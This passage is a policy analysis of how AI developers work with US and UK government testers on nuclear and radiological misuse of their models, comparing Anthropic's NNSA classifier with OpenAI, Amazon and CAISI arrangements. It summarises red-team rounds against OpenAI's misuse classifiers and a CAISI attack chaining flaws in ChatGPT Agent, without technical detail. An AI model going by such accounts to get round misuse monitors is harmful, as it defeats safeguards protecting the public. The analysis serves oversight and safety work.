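| Developer | 1. Government nuclear testers | 2. Indicators supplied | 3. Monitor built from them | 4. Government check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
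| OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon | No | Not public | No | Not public |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under their CAISI agreements | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The last row covers only the agreements these three companies made in 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models for national security risks. The companies may have other arrangements, and their safety frameworks or model reports may describe nuclear tests that the agreements don't mention. Meta has no row because it was in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 round of CAISI agreements.

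"Not public" is a much weaker entry than "no". Before August 2025, Anthropic's row would have had one "yes", for the red teaming, and three entries of "not public", even though work on the classifier had already begun.

### OpenAI supplies the NNSA's laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos share the machine with those at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the NNSA's other two laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists uses that range from treating disease to protecting the power grid. The agreement also supports the laboratories' work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war. For that work, OpenAI promised to review uses selectively and to have its researchers with security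 clearances advise on AI safety.

Supplying a model for research is different from having it checked for misuse. A scientist who uses the model to study how plutonium ages wants good answers and complains when they are bad. A red teamer poses as someone the model should refuse, and reports any useful answer it gives.

The public accounts of Venado are about research. On 28 August 2025, a week after Anthropic announced its classifier, the NNSA (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's models on a classified network. Its examples of the work were plutonium ageing and "effective guardrails against biological threats", and it did not mention testing OpenAI's models for nuclear misuse. OpenAI also says its partnership with the three laboratories supports scientific and technical research.

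OpenAI did expect the January agreement to lead to "broader safety collaborations" on all CBRN risks. It had already worked with Los Alamos to assess whether its most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also mentions earlier joint projects on AI safety and on the reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, but doesn't connect them to nuclear weapons. In May 2026, OpenAI still described nuclear assessment as future work, so the expected collaboration had probably made little progress on nuclear risks.

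OpenAI would be well placed to repeat Anthropic's arrangement. It has staff with security clearances who might be able to read a classified list of indicators, and its models already run on a secure network that the NNSA's laboratories use.

### The nuclear questions put to o1

According to OpenAI's o1 system card, nine outside specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. A senior member of OpenAI's National Security team recruited them, and OpenAI screened them for experience in industry and government. Before they started, they learned the four risk levels, from low to critical, that OpenAI used at the time for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

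This is a serious test, but it does not meet the first condition. Former government experts are still bound by secrecy, and unlike the NNSA, they can't decide what to release.

### How OpenAI classes nuclear risk

When OpenAI tested o1, it assessed nuclear risk within a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which had its own risk levels. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, separated nuclear and radiological risk from biological and chemical risk and gave it less weight.

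OpenAI's framework sorts risks into two classes. "Tracked Categories" cover biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. "Research Categories", which now include nuclear and radiological risk, have no such thresholds because OpenAI is still working out how the harm would happen and how to measure it.

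OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion nuclear risk fails. Severity is unlikely, and measurability is the best guess, given the secrecy around weapon design.

If a model shows a dangerous nuclear ability, OpenAI plans to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government, taking into account the difficulty of handling classified information. Under this plan, OpenAI would have to notice the ability without the government's help. Anthropic involved the government earlier, to look for the ability.

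The framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework and judged that Astra had reached that threshold. Since cybersecurity prompted the revision, there is no particular reason to expect the nuclear category to change.

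OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its definition of CBRN risk includes nuclear weapons, but the rest of the document mostly doesn't address them. Of its three tiers of CBRN ability, the second covers known biological and chemical threats, and the specific threats named in the third are biological. OpenAI says it builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats.

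OpenAI's two reasons are that the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that anyone who had it would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and promises to keep developing threat models and to consult national security experts. Anthropic went to the NNSA for the first of these reasons. Classification is a poor reason to go without a nuclear safeguard, though it is a good reason for a company not to rely on its own tests.

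Neither reason fits radiological weapons very well. A "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs no fissile material or secret warhead design. The framework also sets a fairly low bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Contaminating a city centre could plausibly do that much damage even if few people died.

### Amazon's tests found radiological uplift

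Amazon's evaluations suggest that the radiological gap matters. A model meets Amazon's CBRN threshold if it can teach a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Amazon has reported on two of its Nova models against that threshold, and Nemesys Insights was the outside CBRN assessor for both. Neither report names a government tester, which is slightly surprising because Amazon's cloud business seems to have hosted Claude for the NNSA's own tests.

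*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) presents CBRN results that are almost entirely biological and chemical. The automated tests covered laboratory procedures and hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, with some radiochemistry. Nemesys then chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer without knowing the others' scores. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. This result is worrying for biology, but the paper gives no separate result for nuclear weapons.

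*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the next evaluation, a much larger study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. It measured uplift, the ability people gain from using the model. Nemesys judged the model to be below the CBRN threshold overall, and also for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons individually. But in the radiological part, the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical side of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and adding monitoring for the relevant topics.

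Amazon went from a test to a safeguard without a government agency. This worked for radiological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is public and outside experts can recognise a better plan. Amazon's reassuring finding on nuclear weapons is less certain because its report doesn't describe the graders' backgrounds. The report also omits the size of the radiological effect and the number of participants who worked on nuclear tasks.

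Amazon measured a real increase in ability in only one area, radiological weapons. This matters to anyone copying Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic hasn't said how well it catches questions about dirty bombs. The Forum's study of nuclear security also left out theft of the radioactive sources these bombs would use, so a developer that closely followed both the classifier and the study could still miss this area.

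### Testing through CAISI

Most of the other public arrangements run through CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

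Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined other developers in signing testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which nuclear work would need.

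The announcement does not mention the Department of Energy or the NNSA, but its terms allow both to take part. Evaluators from across government "may participate", and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. When the AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, and its subjects included nuclear and radiological security. The department could therefore take part in this testing from early on. The announcement does not indicate whether the department's weapons experts have examined a model from Google, Microsoft or xAI through the taskforce.

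In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft acknowledges that testing for national security risks depends on the expertise of CAISI, its British counterpart and their partner agencies. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, a kind of red teaming. Microsoft mentions cyberattacks as an example of the risks, but not nuclear weapons.

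OpenAI has been more specific about its results. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that CAISI had evaluated the company's models for more than a year in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and "other national security-relevant domains", which might include nuclear weapons. CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

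The biological work with the UK AI Security Institute is closer to what Anthropic did with the NNSA. From May 2025 the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. Its testers had access to unreleased prototypes, to models without some of their guardrails, and to the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

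This shows that a voluntary testing agreement can produce a better classifier as well as an assessment. But the institute was testing against OpenAI's own definition of biological misuse, which a company can write because most of the science is public. For nuclear weapons, the NNSA's indicators served as the definition, and more rounds of finding and fixing weaknesses can't replace them.

### The executive order of June 2026

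The White House added a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026, but only for cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

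The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The order doesn't mention the Department of Energy or the NNSA, although the lead agencies must coordinate with others "as appropriate". A developer can therefore take part fully without anyone asking its model about nuclear weapons.

Still, the order shows that the government is willing to build a classified test for a whole industry, and the same design could be used for nuclear questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch the agency's mistakes. A nuclear test with the same design would have the same weakness. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

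The objection applies to Anthropic's classifier too, since the NNSA both wrote the indicators and checked the results. If it overlooked a kind of dangerous question when writing the indicators, it probably overlooked the same kind when checking the results. The next developer could ask for a second laboratory that hadn't worked on the indicators to write new test prompts, which would be a fairly inexpensive improvement.

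### CAISI compared with direct work with the NNSA

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, while Anthropic is the only developer known to have built a classifier with the NNSA. The five include xAI, which was not among the six Forum members that agreed in 2025 to share safety information. If the NNSA let CAISI distribute its indicators, CAISI could give them to xAI, which Anthropic's plan would miss. Amazon and Meta, which are Forum members but not among the five, would have to get them some other way.

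The NNSA is stronger on nuclear expertise. Its own staff questioned Claude and judged the answers, whereas CAISI has to borrow nuclear specialists from other agencies. Borrowing can work well if the NNSA can spare the people. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations isn't evidence of nuclear expertise, because it isn't broken down by subject and evaluations of cyber abilities don't require that expertise.

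The two routes also tend to serve different purposes. CAISI often tests a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, to find out what help it could give. Such tests would bear directly on Khlaaf's doubt about whether a chatbot has any dangerous information about nuclear weapons. They wouldn't show the developer which customers are asking dangerous questions, and a good result could even make a monitor seem unnecessary. The NNSA and Anthropic also began by testing the model, but they then spent several more months on the classifier.

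The CAISI agreements do not appear to prevent those extra months of work. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among their purposes, and the UK institute's work with OpenAI followed a similar course in biology. A developer starting now would probably have to begin with CAISI, because the Commerce Department has made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. The developer should ask at the outset for NNSA specialists to take part and for permission to use the existing indicators. Otherwise it may get a confidential assessment of its model but nothing it can use to monitor its users.
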